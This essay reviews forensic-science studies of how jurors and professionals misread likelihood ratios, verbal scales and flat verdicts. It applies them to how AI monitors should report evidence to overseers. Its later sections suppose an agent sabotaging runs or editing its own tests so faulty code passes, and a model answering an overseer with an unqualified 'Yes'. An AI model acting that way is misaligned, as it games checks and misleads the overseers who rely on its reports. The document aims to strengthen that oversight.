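Researchers have looked for the prosecutor's fallacy in two ways. Some ask readers for their own odds or probability and check whether the answer is the one the fallacy would produce. Dale Nance and Scott Morris did this in a 2002 study, as did Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*. Others show readers a written statement that commits the fallacy and ask whether it is correct. Franco Taroni and Colin Aitken used this method in 1998, and so did Thompson and Newman and Bali and colleagues. The two methods give very different results:

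| Study | What readers did | Share who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Nance and Morris | Gave their own probability | 2% with a random match probability, 8% with a likelihood ratio |
| Thompson and colleagues | Gave their own odds | 13% with an explanation of the ratio, 17% without |
| Taroni and Aitken | Judged written statements | 15% of criminal justice professionals, 32% of forensic science students, 69% of forensic medicine students |
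| Thompson and Newman | Judged written statements | 26% with words, 78% with a random match probability, 86% with a likelihood ratio |
| Bali and colleagues | Judged a written statement | 74% with a random match probability, 84% with words, 93% with a likelihood ratio |

Morrison and colleagues think the high figures may come from careless reading. The fallacious statement is often worded much like the testimony, so someone who has just read that the DNA results are 100 times more probable if the defendant is the source may not notice that "it is 100 times more likely that the DNA came from the defendant" means something else. Thompson and Newman found that readers tended to accept whichever misstatement most resembled the format they had seen. The 84% that Bali and colleagues recorded for evidence in words is harder to explain this way.

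The gap also appears within a single group. In Thompson and Schumann's second experiment, 29% of students accepted the argument for the prosecutor's fallacy, but only 4% ever gave the answer of 99% that follows from it.

The low figures also have a weakness, because researchers count an error only when the reader gives the exact number the fallacy produces. A reader who mistakes a ratio of 25 for odds of 25 to 1, then lowers the answer from 96% to 90% to be safe, commits the fallacy but isn't counted. The true rate may therefore be well above 2%, but the 93% figure is poor evidence that nearly everyone reasons this way.

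### Judges, lawyers and forensic staff

Most of these volunteers had no legal training. The Dutch study *Bijkans begrepen?* ("Almost understood?"; de Keijser, Elffers and colleagues, 2009) tested people whose work involves reading forensic reports. The researchers sent two fictional reports to criminal judges, defence lawyers and staff of the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), which paid for the research. They received replies from 118 judges, 69 lawyers and 99 NFI staff.

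One report compared tape from a robbery with a roll from the suspect's home, and the other compared security camera images with a photograph of a suspect. Each gave a likelihood ratio in words or as a mark on a line, so the results are only indirect evidence about numerical ratios. In the verbal version of the second report, the findings were "much more probable" if the images showed the suspect than if they showed someone else. Readers judged seven statements about what each report meant.

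The judges and lawyers got about 4.3 of the seven right on average, and the forensic staff got 5.2. Guessing would average 3.5. More than 80% of the judges and lawyers accepted a statement that contained the prosecutor's fallacy. Among the forensic staff, 58% accepted such a statement for the tape and 63% for the images, even though 85% of the staff had taken a course on Bayesian reasoning about evidence. The mark on the line worked no better than the words.

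Before these readers judged the written statements, de Keijser and colleagues asked them to put each conclusion in their own words, and they often made the same error there. One reader summed up a report as "It is him." Careless reading of the statements could again have inflated the figures, but the readers' own summaries are good evidence that professionals commit the fallacy without prompting.

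The judges, lawyers and forensic staff were also unaware of their mistakes. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges and lawyers rated their own understanding at 5.3 on average, and the forensic staff rated theirs at 6.2. Training, experience and comfort with figures explained almost none of the variation in the judges' and lawyers' scores. In a preliminary study, students of technical subjects made mistakes as often as law students. The lawyers' results may not be typical of their profession, because only 19% of those invited replied.

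Later Dutch studies are somewhat more encouraging. In *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by professionals and students*, van Straalen, de Poot and colleagues gave fingerprint reports to 269 professionals in criminal investigation or law. The professionals got about a quarter of the questions about the reports' meaning wrong. When a report gave a likelihood ratio of 5 million, around 40% of readers agreed that the print was more than 50% likely to be the suspect's. Van Straalen and colleagues counted this as the prosecutor's fallacy because the report had given no such probability.

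Morrison and colleagues object that these readers may have combined the ratio with their own prior odds, as they should. The objection is strong, because with a ratio of 5 million, any prior odds better than 1 to 5 million put the suspect above 50%. In a separate study, *Likelihood ratios in psychological expert opinion, and their reception by professional judges*, 79 Dutch judges read a psychologist's report that used likelihood ratios. They understood it satisfactorily, both in their own opinion and on a test.

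The NFI has used a footnote in its reports to warn that the conclusion is not the probability that a hypothesis is true. The warning is accurate, but experiments with much longer explanations give little reason to expect a footnote to stop readers from misreading the conclusion that way.

### Explanations and conversion charts

In most experiments, the expert states a number without explaining it, but in court a lawyer could ask what the number means. Thompson and colleagues therefore made videos in which an expert on voice comparison reported a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000. In some, the expert also explained what a likelihood ratio is and how to combine it with prior odds.

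The explanation made little difference. Of the 232 people who heard it, 31 (13%) gave answers that fitted the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 47 of the 272 (17%) who did not hear it. A gap of this size could easily be due to chance. Only 7 people who heard the explanation, and 2 who did not, changed their odds by exactly the right factor. These counts leave out answers from people who started at even odds, because the correct answer and the fallacy then give the same number.

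The explanation had flaws that could account for some of this. It used an example ratio of 4, so listeners had to apply the method to a different number. Its first example also started from even prior odds, which may have taught listeners the fallacy. Morrison and colleagues recommend repeating the test with an explanation that uses the ratio from the case and uneven prior odds. Only one study in their review has compared testimony with and without an explanation.

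Nance and Morris gave some readers a chart to spare them the arithmetic. It listed possible prior probabilities and, next to each, the posterior probability that the reported ratio would produce. A reader who thought the suspect 20% likely to be guilty could look up the posterior in that row. When the reported ratio was 25, the median effective ratio was between 4.5 and 9.0 without the chart and between 4.1 and 5.4 with it. In a later study with a far larger reported ratio, the median was 7.0 with or without the chart.

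The chart removed the need to calculate, so difficulty with multiplication cannot be the main reason readers give evidence too little weight. Readers may have ignored the chart or not believed its answers.

### A percentage about the suspect or a count of people

The two wordings in Thompson and Schumann's ski mask experiment contained the same information. But a 2% chance that an innocent suspect would match makes the reader think about how unlikely a coincidence would be for this suspect, while a count of 20,000 people makes the reader think about everyone else who could have worn the mask. According to Thompson and Newman, Jonathan Koehler and colleagues also found that people gave a DNA match less weight when the wording made it easier to imagine that someone else could match.

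The count made the prosecutor's fallacy much rarer, but it worsened the more common error of underestimating the probability of guilt. The average estimate was 72% with the percentage and 53% with the count, when Bayes' rule called for more than 90%.

Counts can be more useful if they include the base rate, in which case psychologists call them *natural frequencies*. In the earlier medical example, 107 of 1,000 people tested positive, and 8 of the 107 had the disease. Gerd Gigerenzer, Ralph Hertwig, Samuel Lindsey and others have argued that people reason more easily with frequencies than with probabilities. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, describe natural frequencies as the gold standard for explaining a single diagnostic test, though perhaps less suitable for a series of tests. A statement that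 20,000 people in the city would match isn't a natural frequency, because it leaves out how likely the suspect was to be guilty before the match was considered. The expert in a trial usually has no agreed figure for that.

Thompson and Newman expected random match probabilities to work better than likelihood ratios, partly because people can easily picture them as counts. They described a criminal trial with either DNA or shoeprint evidence to 541 people. The results supported their prediction only for shoeprints, where the verdicts changed with the strength of the evidence only when the expert gave a random match probability. For DNA, the verdicts changed with the strength of the evidence in every format.

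### When it is reasonable to give evidence less weight

Readers who discount an expert's number may have good reasons. A random match probability covers only coincidence. A laboratory can also mix up samples, and the police can plant evidence. If m is the random match probability and e is the chance that something else would produce a false match, the likelihood ratio of a reported match is roughly

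1 / (m + e).

Suppose a reader thinks that e is 1 in 200. The ratios that Ribeiro and colleagues used are then worth the following:

| Ratio based on coincidence alone | Ratio after allowing for a 1 in 200 chance of another false match |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 55 | 43 |
| 550 | 147 |
| 5,500 | 193 |
| 550,000 | 200 |

A sensible reader with this doubt would treat the last two ratios almost identically and give them little more weight than 550. The apparent ceiling on people's responses could therefore reflect good judgment. But the same doubt cannot explain why readers responded about equally to 5 and 55. It also does not easily explain the largest gaps. To justify treating a reported ratio of 1 million as if it were below ten, a reader would have to believe that more than 1 in 10 innocent suspects would falsely match.

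Thompson and Newman tested this explanation by asking readers how likely they thought a coincidence, a laboratory error and a frame-up were. They used the answers to calculate how much weight each reader should have given the match. Readers' judgments of DNA evidence were consistent with the calculation, but they gave shoeprint evidence less weight than their answers justified. In earlier research that Thompson and Newman describe, people from a county jury pool gave DNA evidence too much weight when the risk of laboratory error was high.

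Readers may also have answered a different question from the one the expert addressed. In seven of the papers Morrison and colleagues reviewed, the expert's ratio concerned who had left the trace, but the researchers asked readers about guilt. A juror can accept that the defendant's shoe made the print and still think the defendant had an innocent reason to be there.

Distrust therefore explains some of the underweighting, and perhaps most of it for DNA, but not all. To separate distrust from misunderstanding, Morrison and colleagues recommend asking readers both what they now believe and what they would believe if they accepted the expert's ratio and applied Bayes' rule to it. A reader who gets only the second answer right understands the number but does not trust it.

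### Numbers in a report on an AI system

None of these experiments tested people who oversee AI systems, who differ from jurors in ways that could make them better or worse at reading these numbers. The results still give designers a list of likely failures. For example, an overseer who sees one kind of alert with a likelihood ratio of 500 and, on another day, a second kind with a ratio of 50,000 may think of both as strong evidence. If 1 run in 10,000 involves sabotage, the chance of sabotage is 5% after the first alert and 83% after the second. Reporting those probabilities makes it much clearer which alert justifies stopping the agent.

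This is a reason to state the resulting probability in the report, along with the ratio and the base rate. Nance and Morris's chart, the closest test of this idea, did not help. But their readers had to choose a row themselves, whereas a developer with good records could fill in the base rate. None of these studies tested a report with all three numbers, so the case for one is an inference.

A developer who knows the base rate well enough can also use natural frequencies, which forensic experts can rarely do. "A harmless run has only a 0.1% chance of triggering this alert" invites the prosecutor's fallacy. "About ten harmless runs a week trigger this alert" could lead an overseer to dismiss every alert. "Of about eleven alerts like this each week, one is real sabotage" avoids both problems.

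Overseers are also likely to discount a number that seems too good to be true, and nobody will know by how much. A monitor's developer can reduce the need for discounting by calculating the likelihood ratio from tests of how often the monitor flags sabotage and how often it flags harmless runs. A false alarm rate from such tests already includes the monitor's mistakes, whereas a random match probability leaves out the laboratory's. The overseer then only has to judge whether the tests resemble the runs in question, and the report can include the information needed to do so.

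## Reporting strength in words: verbal scales and hedges

Because readers struggle with likelihood ratios, many laboratories report a phrase such as "moderate support", with or without the number. AI models do something similar when they write "probably" or "I think". Phrases are easier to read than numbers, but people who hear that a finding gives weak support for a claim often mistakenly treat it as a reason to doubt the claim.

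### What the phrases stand for

A *verbal scale* is a fixed list of phrases, each assigned to a range of likelihood ratios. Morrison and colleagues present one based on the 2015 guideline of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes. In *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory*, Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues (2016) proposed another for their own institution, the School of Criminal Justice in Lausanne.

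| Likelihood ratio | European scale | Lausanne scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak support | Weak or limited support |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support | Strong support |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support | Very strong support |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong support | Extremely strong support |
| 1 million and above | Extremely strong support | Extremely strong support |

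On the European scale, a ratio between 0.5 and 2 supports neither hypothesis, whereas in Lausanne weak support begins just above 1. When the findings favour the rival hypothesis, the examiner swaps the two hypotheses and uses the same phrases.

A ratio of 500 is therefore "moderately strong" in one laboratory and "strong" in another. Neither laboratory is wrong, because the ranges are conventions. The British version, which the Association of Forensic Science Providers published in 2009, is almost identical to the European one. Thompson points out that the association chose the phrases by judging what lay readers would understand, without testing them.

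Under the European guideline, examiners should settle on a number first and then look up the phrase. An examiner who starts from the phrase may never compare the probability of the findings under each hypothesis.

Morrison and colleagues also object to the word "support". "The findings strongly support H₁" leaves out the comparison that a likelihood ratio expresses, whereas "the findings are much more probable if H₁ is true than if H₂ is true" includes it. None of the papers in their review tested the second wording. But the Dutch judges and lawyers saw it in one report, and most still accepted the prosecutor's fallacy, so stating the comparison doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the error.

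### Why laboratories adopted words

Marquis and colleagues trace verbal scales to the forensic scientist Ian Evett, who proposed one in 1987. One argument for it was that wording such as "the results support this account rather than that one" limits the examiner to evaluating the results, instead of the probability that the suspect is the source.

Another argument for verbal scales was that examiners in fields with little data, such as handwriting, are uncomfortable giving a figure, because it suggests a calculation that nobody did. Most people also prefer to hear about uncertainty in words. A shared scale also gives every department of a laboratory the same vocabulary, so a ratio of 1,000 gets the same phrase whether it comes from glass or DNA.

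An examiner who lacks the data for an exact ratio but knows its rough size can give a range instead of using words. The British regulator and the European network both accept a single ratio, a range such as 10 to 100, or an equivalent phrase, according to *2.6 Communicating uncertainty*, guidance from LRCFS, a forensic research centre at the University of Dundee.

Marquis and colleagues regard phrases as a stopgap that laboratories could drop if readers became as familiar with likelihood ratios as most people are with metres. Until then, they advise against giving a phrase without its number. One reason is that readers need the numbers to combine independent findings, which they do by multiplying the ratios. Two independent findings that each give "moderate support" could have a combined ratio of anything from 100 to nearly 10,000.

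### When weak support counts against a claim

In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) ran two experiments in which students and online volunteers read about a case involving shoeprint evidence. Some readers saw the examiner's conclusion as a likelihood ratio of 4.5, and others saw the matching phrase from the British scale, "weak or limited" support.

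According to *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from the US National Association of Science Writers, readers who saw the number thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before, but more than half of those who saw the phrase thought him less likely to be. Martire and colleagues named this the *weak-evidence effect*, in which a reader takes a statement of weak support for a claim as evidence against it.

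The mistake can be large. A reader who starts at a probability of 20% and receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 should move to 53%. A reader who instead drops to 15% ends up further from the right answer than if they had ignored the evidence.

The effect also went in only one direction. In the second experiment, some readers were told that the evidence gave weak or limited support to the defence's hypothesis, and the median reader did not treat this as evidence of guilt. So the negative sound of "weak" can't be the only cause. The difference may arise because readers expect the prosecution to present its best evidence and conclude from a weak finding that it has nothing better, but this is a guess.

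In 2014 the same group tested whether another format would help. They gave 404 people a summary of a burglary trial and varied how the expert reported the strength of the evidence. Morrison and colleagues list how many readers took the weak incriminating evidence the wrong way:

| What readers saw | Share who took weak support as evidence against guilt |
|---|---|
| The phrase alone | 64% |
| A mark on a line between the two hypotheses | 38% |
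| The phrase and the whole scale, with its numerical ranges | 32% |
| The number alone | 13% |

More than a third of readers took the evidence as pointing away from guilt, even though they could see that the mark was just on the incriminating side of the line's midpoint. Some of the 13% who misread the number may not have been paying attention. Thompson and colleagues suggested this explanation for similar answers in their own online experiment. If the same share of readers was inattentive in every group, the phrase itself misled about half of those who saw only the phrase.

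The Association of Forensic Science Providers and a 2025 international standard, ISO 21043-5, recommend printing the whole scale in the report. Marquis and colleagues disagree, because a reader who sees "weak" at the bottom of a list may conclude that the finding is useless compared with findings in other cases, when only what it adds to this case matters. A ratio of 10 can settle a case in which the other evidence is already strong. Marquis and colleagues also cite a study by Sjerps and Biesheuvel in which people disagreed about the strength of the findings even after seeing every phrase on the scale.

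These concerns are reasonable, but the experiment is better evidence than the argument, and in the experiment, presenting the whole scale halved the error. Giving the number alone reduced the error further, and it doesn't lead readers to compare the case with others. A laboratory that is willing to print the number needs the scale much less.

Marquis and colleagues instead suggest splitting the conclusion into two sentences. The first gives the direction of the evidence and names both hypotheses, and the second gives the strength. In one of their cases, an examiner compared the signature on a disputed document with Mr Jones's. The report would say that the results support the proposition that an unknown person, rather than Mr Jones, signed the document. It would then describe this support as weak or limited, because the results are about 10 times more probable if an unknown person signed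 than if Mr Jones did. Stating the direction first should make it harder for readers to reverse. Marquis and colleagues hope this works, but they report no test of it.

### How strong the other phrases sound

Mullen and colleagues (2014), in *Perception problems of the verbal scale*, showed 400 volunteers extracts from invented expert statements and asked how strong each phrase sounded. They called their results preliminary but concluded that lay people seriously misunderstand the scale and that it fails in its purpose. Martire and Watkins later found that "weak or limited" was the only phrase whose perceived strength fell within its intended range. Marquis and colleagues report that psychology students ranked the terms used by American forensic dentists in the opposite order to the one intended.

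These studies asked people to rate a phrase on its own, which is hard. People are unreliable when they rate the loudness of a sound from 1 to 10, but they can say which of two sounds is louder. In *Perceived strength of forensic scientists reporting statements about source conclusions*, William Thompson, Rebecca Grady, Eric Lai and Hal Stern therefore showed American adults two statements about a fingerprint or DNA comparison and asked which was stronger evidence that the items had a common source. Each person judged about sixteen random pairs, and a statistical model combined the answers into a ranking.

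People judged "weak support" and "moderate support" to be about as strong as the ratios that the British scale assigns to them. The scale reserves "extremely strong support" for ratios above 1 million, but for DNA, people judged it about as strong as a ratio of 100,000. For fingerprints, they judged it about as strong as "a practical certainty" that the suspect made the print.

Thompson doubts that laboratories need a stronger phrase for fingerprints. In the largest test of their accuracy, examiners wrongly attributed about 1 in 588 pairs of prints from different people to the same person, so the likelihood ratio of an identification is probably closer to 1,000 than to 100,000. "Extremely strong support" would overstate it. He prefers the wording a US Army laboratory adopted, which says that the chance of so much correspondence between prints from different sources is "considered extremely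 low". People ranked the strength of this wording between random match probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

The bare statement that two fingerprints "match" also ranked as extremely strong. To an examiner, the word means only that the prints share features, which many other prints might have too. Thompson advises examiners to use it cautiously, if at all.

"Weak support" ranked where it should, even though many of Martire's readers misread it, because the two experiments measured different things. Someone can correctly rank "weak support" below "strong support" and still lower their estimate of guilt on hearing "weak support". A ranking also can't show whether people give any of the statements the weight it deserves. Designers who test wording for overseers should therefore ask readers what they believe after reading a statement, as well as which phrase sounds stronger.

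### Words or numbers

Morrison and colleagues concluded that numbers are better at preventing the weak-evidence effect, but phrases may be better at preventing the prosecutor's fallacy.

The evidence for this conclusion is stronger for the advantage of numbers than for the advantage of phrases. The advantage of numbers is based on people's own estimates of guilt, and the gap between 64% and 13% is wide. The evidence for phrases comes largely from Thompson and Newman's experiment, in which only the readers of numbers saw misstatements worded like the testimony they had read. Bali and colleagues found no such clear advantage for phrases.

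Verbal phrases also did nothing to correct the more common problem of giving strong evidence too little weight. A designer who has a reliable number therefore has good reason to report it.

### Whether a model's phrases mean what people think

A forensic examiner who writes "strong support" has a published scale to follow, but a language model that writes "very likely" usually has none. The model's phrases also describe how likely an answer is to be right, rather than how strongly one finding supports it. This raises the questions of whether a phrase corresponds to the probability a person would attach to it, and whether the model at least uses it consistently.

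Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied the first question. From earlier psychology research they collected 115 phrases and the probabilities that people attach to them, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then had models answer questions using such phrases, and calculated which value for each phrase would best predict whether the answer was correct. For OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of science questions, some of the values were:

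| Phrase | Value people give it | Value that best fits GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Confident | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

By this measure, "I think" from GPT-4o deserved twice the confidence of "very likely". The results show that a reader can't assume a model's phrases have their usual human meaning, but the right-hand column is not a reliable guide to what they do mean. Its values come from a fitting procedure that also pulls phrases with similar wording towards each other, so they are not the share of answers that were correct. A value of exactly zero for "likely" is hard to believe. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all received the same value to three decimal places, which suggests that there was little data on each. GPT-4o is also several generations old.

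With the human values, the phrases still separated correct answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics. When a correct answer was compared with a wrong one, the correct answer had the more confident wording only about 41% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Values fitted to the model raised this to around 60%.

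Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined whether models use hedges such as "perhaps" consistently. Even if a model used "perhaps" in an unusual way, a reader could learn its meaning if the model always used it the same way. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions.

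To estimate how confident a model was in a sentence, the researchers had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If 2 out of 10 did, the confidence was 80%. They averaged these figures over all the sentences in which the model used a given phrase.

Within one set of questions, a phrase's average predicted new sentences containing it fairly well, with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the average to a different set, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points. An overseer who learns what "probably" means when an agent answers medical questions could therefore be far wrong about what it means when the same agent does arithmetic.

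The phrases also bunched together, so a model's confidence differed little from one to the next. Most models kept their phrases in roughly the same order across question sets. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the average rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. But this figure counted "no hedge" as a phrase. When Liu and Cohan removed the sentences without hedges, the correlation fell to 0.27. A reader could therefore learn much less from which hedge this model chose than from whether it hedged at all.

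Larger models were usually more consistent across subjects, but their phrases were no easier to tell apart. Telling a model that it was good at sensing its own uncertainty made the phrases bunch even more tightly in all four models tested this way.

Repeated answers are an imperfect measure of confidence, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Both papers also used exam-style questions and models older than the current generation, so newer models reporting on long tasks could do better or worse. Still, the papers show that "very likely" from a model may not mean what it would mean from a colleague.

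Developers could instead choose the phrase for the model. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, estimated how confident an answer sounded and corrected that figure using questions with known answers. They then found hedges that convey the corrected figure and had a language model rewrite the answer with them. Across five models and three question sets, this improved calibration by up to 58%, meaning that how confident the answers sounded more closely matched how often they were right.

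Like the European guideline, their method puts the number first and the phrase second. It gives each hedge a spread of values because people disagree about what a phrase means. Its weakness is that language models, not people, judged how confident each hedge sounds. Given what Duan and colleagues found, human readers need to check those judgments before anyone relies on them.

### Printing the number beside the phrase

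Climate scientists and intelligence analysts also use fixed vocabularies, though theirs describe the probability of a conclusion. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 80% to 95%.

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) gave people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports. Readers who saw only the probability phrases understood them as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When each phrase appeared with its numerical range, readers came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished the phrases better. The pattern held across 17 languages.

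This is good evidence for printing a number beside a model's stated confidence, which is also a probability. It is less direct evidence for printing a likelihood ratio beside a monitor's findings, because likelihood ratios are less familiar than percentages. The forensic experiments tested something similar. Martire and colleagues found that printing the whole scale with its ranges reduced the weak-evidence effect, but they did not test a phrase with only its own number beside it.

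Adding a number to a phrase such as "very likely" helps only if the number is accurate. If a model makes up both "very likely" and "90%", the reader gets the same unreliable judgment in two forms.

### A monitor that finds "limited evidence of test tampering"

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug, and automated tests will check its work. The agent could cheat by changing the tests so that faulty code passes. A monitor examines the run, finds that the agent edited a test file, and reports "limited evidence of test tampering".

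An overseer could read this in several ways. Martire's experiments would predict the most dangerous reading, which is that the monitor looked for tampering and found hardly any, so the run is probably fine. "Limited" could also mean that the agent tampered with only a few tests, or that the monitor could see only part of the log. If a language model wrote the report, the word may not correspond to any fixed range of likelihood ratios.

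Suppose the developer has measured how often agents make such edits. They appear in 30% of runs with tampering and 6% of honest runs, so the likelihood ratio is 5, which is weak support on the European scale. About 1 in 20 runs of this kind involves tampering, so 1,000 runs would include 50 with tampering and 950 honest ones. Such an edit would appear in 15 of the runs with tampering and 57 of the honest runs. The chance that a run with this edit involves tampering is therefore 15 in 72, or about 21%.

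A better report would be:

> **This finding makes test tampering more likely.** The agent edited a file containing the tests for its own code. Such edits are about 5 times more common in runs with tampering than in honest runs, which is weak support for tampering. About 5% of runs like this one involve tampering, and this finding raises the chance for this run to about 21%.

The opening sentence gives the direction of the evidence before words like "weak" appear, as Marquis and colleagues recommend. The phrase "weak support" follows the number it stands for, so a designer could omit it without losing anything. The last two figures make the weak-evidence effect hard to fall into, because the overseer can see that the probability rises from 5% to 21%, and that tampering is still unlikely but the edit is worth a few minutes' reading.

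If the developer has not measured these rates, the report should leave out the ratio and the probabilities. It can still open with the direction and describe the edit, so that the overseer knows what to look at. No experiment has yet tested the two versions against each other on people who oversee AI systems. The case for the longer version comes from studies of mock jurors and readers of climate reports.

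## Flat verdicts, clean results and claims of success

A phrase such as "moderate support" gives readers at least a rough idea of how strong the evidence is. Fingerprint examiners in the United States traditionally gave no indication of strength. They reported that the same finger had made two prints ("identification"), that different fingers had made them ("exclusion"), or that the comparison was "inconclusive". Reports on AI systems often take the same form, such as "no issues found" from a monitor or "task completed" from an agent.

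### Why examiners reported verdicts

*After Uniqueness* (2018), an article for lawyers and judges about forensic testimony, traces these verdicts to the belief that such features are unique, which examiners of bullets and shoeprints shared. On this view a clear match left no uncertainty to report, and some examiners claimed complete certainty and an error rate of zero.

Most experts now accept that an examiner who reports an identification has decided that the evidence is strong enough, but there is no generally accepted rule for how strong it must be. One examiner might require a very high probability that the suspect is the source, which depends on the prior odds, while another might require a very high likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on them. Both write "identification", so the court cannot tell from the word which method the examiner used or where the threshold was.

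Many examiners would still rather give a verdict. *Mt. Everest—We Are Going to Lose Many* (2021) summarises a survey of fingerprint examiners funded by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics. About two thirds of respondents thought it inappropriate to report probabilities. They worried most that defence lawyers would exploit the uncertainty, or that others in the justice system would misunderstand it.

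*Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence* (Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich, 2018) describes an experiment in which a nationally representative sample of American adults eligible for jury service read about a robbery. An examiner had compared the defendant's fingerprints with prints from the scene. Some readers saw a flat verdict, and others saw one of several probabilities of different strengths. Strong probabilities were about as effective as the verdict at persuading readers that the defendant had left the prints and that he had committed the robbery. Prosecutors therefore seem to lose little by presenting a probability instead of a verdict when the evidence is strong.

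The worry about misunderstanding has more support. Readers gave less weight to the weaker probabilistic evidence but otherwise did not distinguish between the probabilities. They seem to have turned the numbers back into a rough verdict.

### What a threshold throws away

Suppose a laboratory reports an identification whenever the likelihood ratio is at least 10,000, and calls any other similar-looking pair of prints inconclusive. In each of three cases, 1,000 people could have left the print, and before the comparison each was equally likely to have done so.

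| Likelihood ratio | Verdict | Probability that the suspect left the print |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | Inconclusive | 90.8% |
| 10,100 | Identification | 91.0% |
| 10 million | Identification | 99.99% |

The top two rows show the cliff-edge effect, in which nearly identical evidence gets different verdicts. The bottom two rows get the same verdict, although the chance that someone else left the print is 9% in one case and 1 in 10,000 in the other. A court with other evidence to weigh needs to know which of these cases it has.

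### Keeping a verdict when someone has to act

An overseer who receives a score must still decide whether to release an agent's code or hold it back, and a threshold settled in advance makes that choice faster and more consistent. Verdicts are also easier to test than scores. Thompson points out that researchers can measure error rates fairly simply when examiners choose from a few categories, but need much more data to check a continuous scale.

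In *Promoting transparency in forensic science by integrating categorical and evaluative reporting*, Sigman and Williams (2023) suggest keeping the verdict and showing how it was reached. One of their examples is fire investigation, where an American standard requires the analyst to report debris as positive or negative for traces of a flammable liquid. They recommend that analysts score samples whose contents the testers know. The laboratory can then plot, for every possible threshold score, the share of real traces it would detect against the share of clean samples it would wrongly report as positive.

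The best threshold depends on the prior odds and on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that acting on a false positive costs A and failing to act on a real problem costs B. Acting is worthwhile when the posterior odds of a problem are greater than A/B. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as requiring

likelihood ratio > (A / B) ÷ prior odds.

For example, suppose 1 in 100 of an agent's code changes contains a serious security flaw, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. Holding back a sound change wastes one hour, and releasing a flawed one leads to 50 hours of repairs. The overseer should hold back any change if the likelihood ratio for a flaw is above about 2. If the same code will run in a hospital, where a flaw would do harm equivalent to 5,000 hours of work, the threshold drops to about 0.02. The overseer should then hold the change back unless the evidence is at least 50 times more probable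 if the change is sound than if it is flawed.

A model that reviews code may not know where the code will run. If it reports only "approved", it has guessed on the overseer's behalf how serious a mistake would be. If it also reports the strength of its evidence and the threshold it used, a hospital can reject code that was approved by a standard suited to a video game.

But the method needs many test cases. In the demonstration that Sigman and Williams cite, three analysts each scored 20 samples of fire debris, which is far too few to distinguish a 1% false positive rate from a 5% rate.

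### How the FBI's hair examiners overstated their findings

Before DNA testing of hair became routine at the FBI around 2000, examiners compared hairs under a microscope. They could see that a hair from a crime scene looked like a suspect's, but nobody knew how many other people had hair with the same features. An examiner could therefore properly say only that the suspect might be the source. After three men convicted partly on FBI hair testimony were exonerated, the bureau agreed to review its old cases with the Justice Department, an association of defence lawyers and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people.

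*FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (Innocence Project, 2015) gives the first results of a review of FBI hair examiners' testimony. The reviewers found 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony counted against the defendant, and in 257 of them (96%) the examiner made erroneous statements. Of the 28 examiners, 26 made such statements in court or in a laboratory report. At least 35 of the defendants were sentenced to death, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases.

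"Error" had a special meaning here, which Cole, Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, explain. The reviewers counted testimony as erroneous if the examiner:

- stated or implied that the hair came from one particular person;
- gave a probability, or called such a match rare, without valid statistics;
- cited the number of hairs examined over a career as a reason to believe the match.

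All of these overstate the evidence, but the hair may still have come from the defendant. The 96% is therefore not how often examiners linked hairs to the wrong people, which the review did not measure.

By 2018 the reviewers had found errors in 450 of 484 trial transcripts (93%) but in 856 of 1,729 written reports (50%). Cole and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that examiners made stronger claims in court because they wanted to help win the case. Testimony is also longer than a report, which leaves more room for mistakes, and unlike the reports, it did not follow a template. The two sets of documents may not be comparable, because many cases with only a report probably ended in guilty pleas. The FBI has never published the transcripts or a full account of its methods, so outsiders cannot check the counts.

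Even careful wording did not protect innocent defendants. Cole and colleagues studied 125 people whose wrongful convictions involved hair evidence, most of it from state and local laboratories. In 61% of the cases where state or local experts had linked the defendant to a hair, the experts used only wording that the FBI's rules would have allowed, such as "similar" or "consistent with". At Steven Avery's 1985 trial for rape, an expert testified that a hair on his shirt was consistent with the victim's. She conceded this meant only that a match was "not impossible". The jury convicted Avery, and he was later exonerated.

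These cases include no acquittals for comparison, so they cannot show how much the hair evidence influenced the juries. They show that a true statement can still leave jurors to guess its value as evidence. The phrase "behaviour consistent with sabotage" in a monitor's report has the same defect unless the report says roughly how often harmless agents behave that way.

The gap between reports and testimony suggests a similar risk for AI models. A model might write a careful report and then answer simply "Yes" when an overseer asks, "So is it safe to release?" Developers who set rules for the wording of reports should also apply them to answers to follow-up questions.

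### When a search finds nothing

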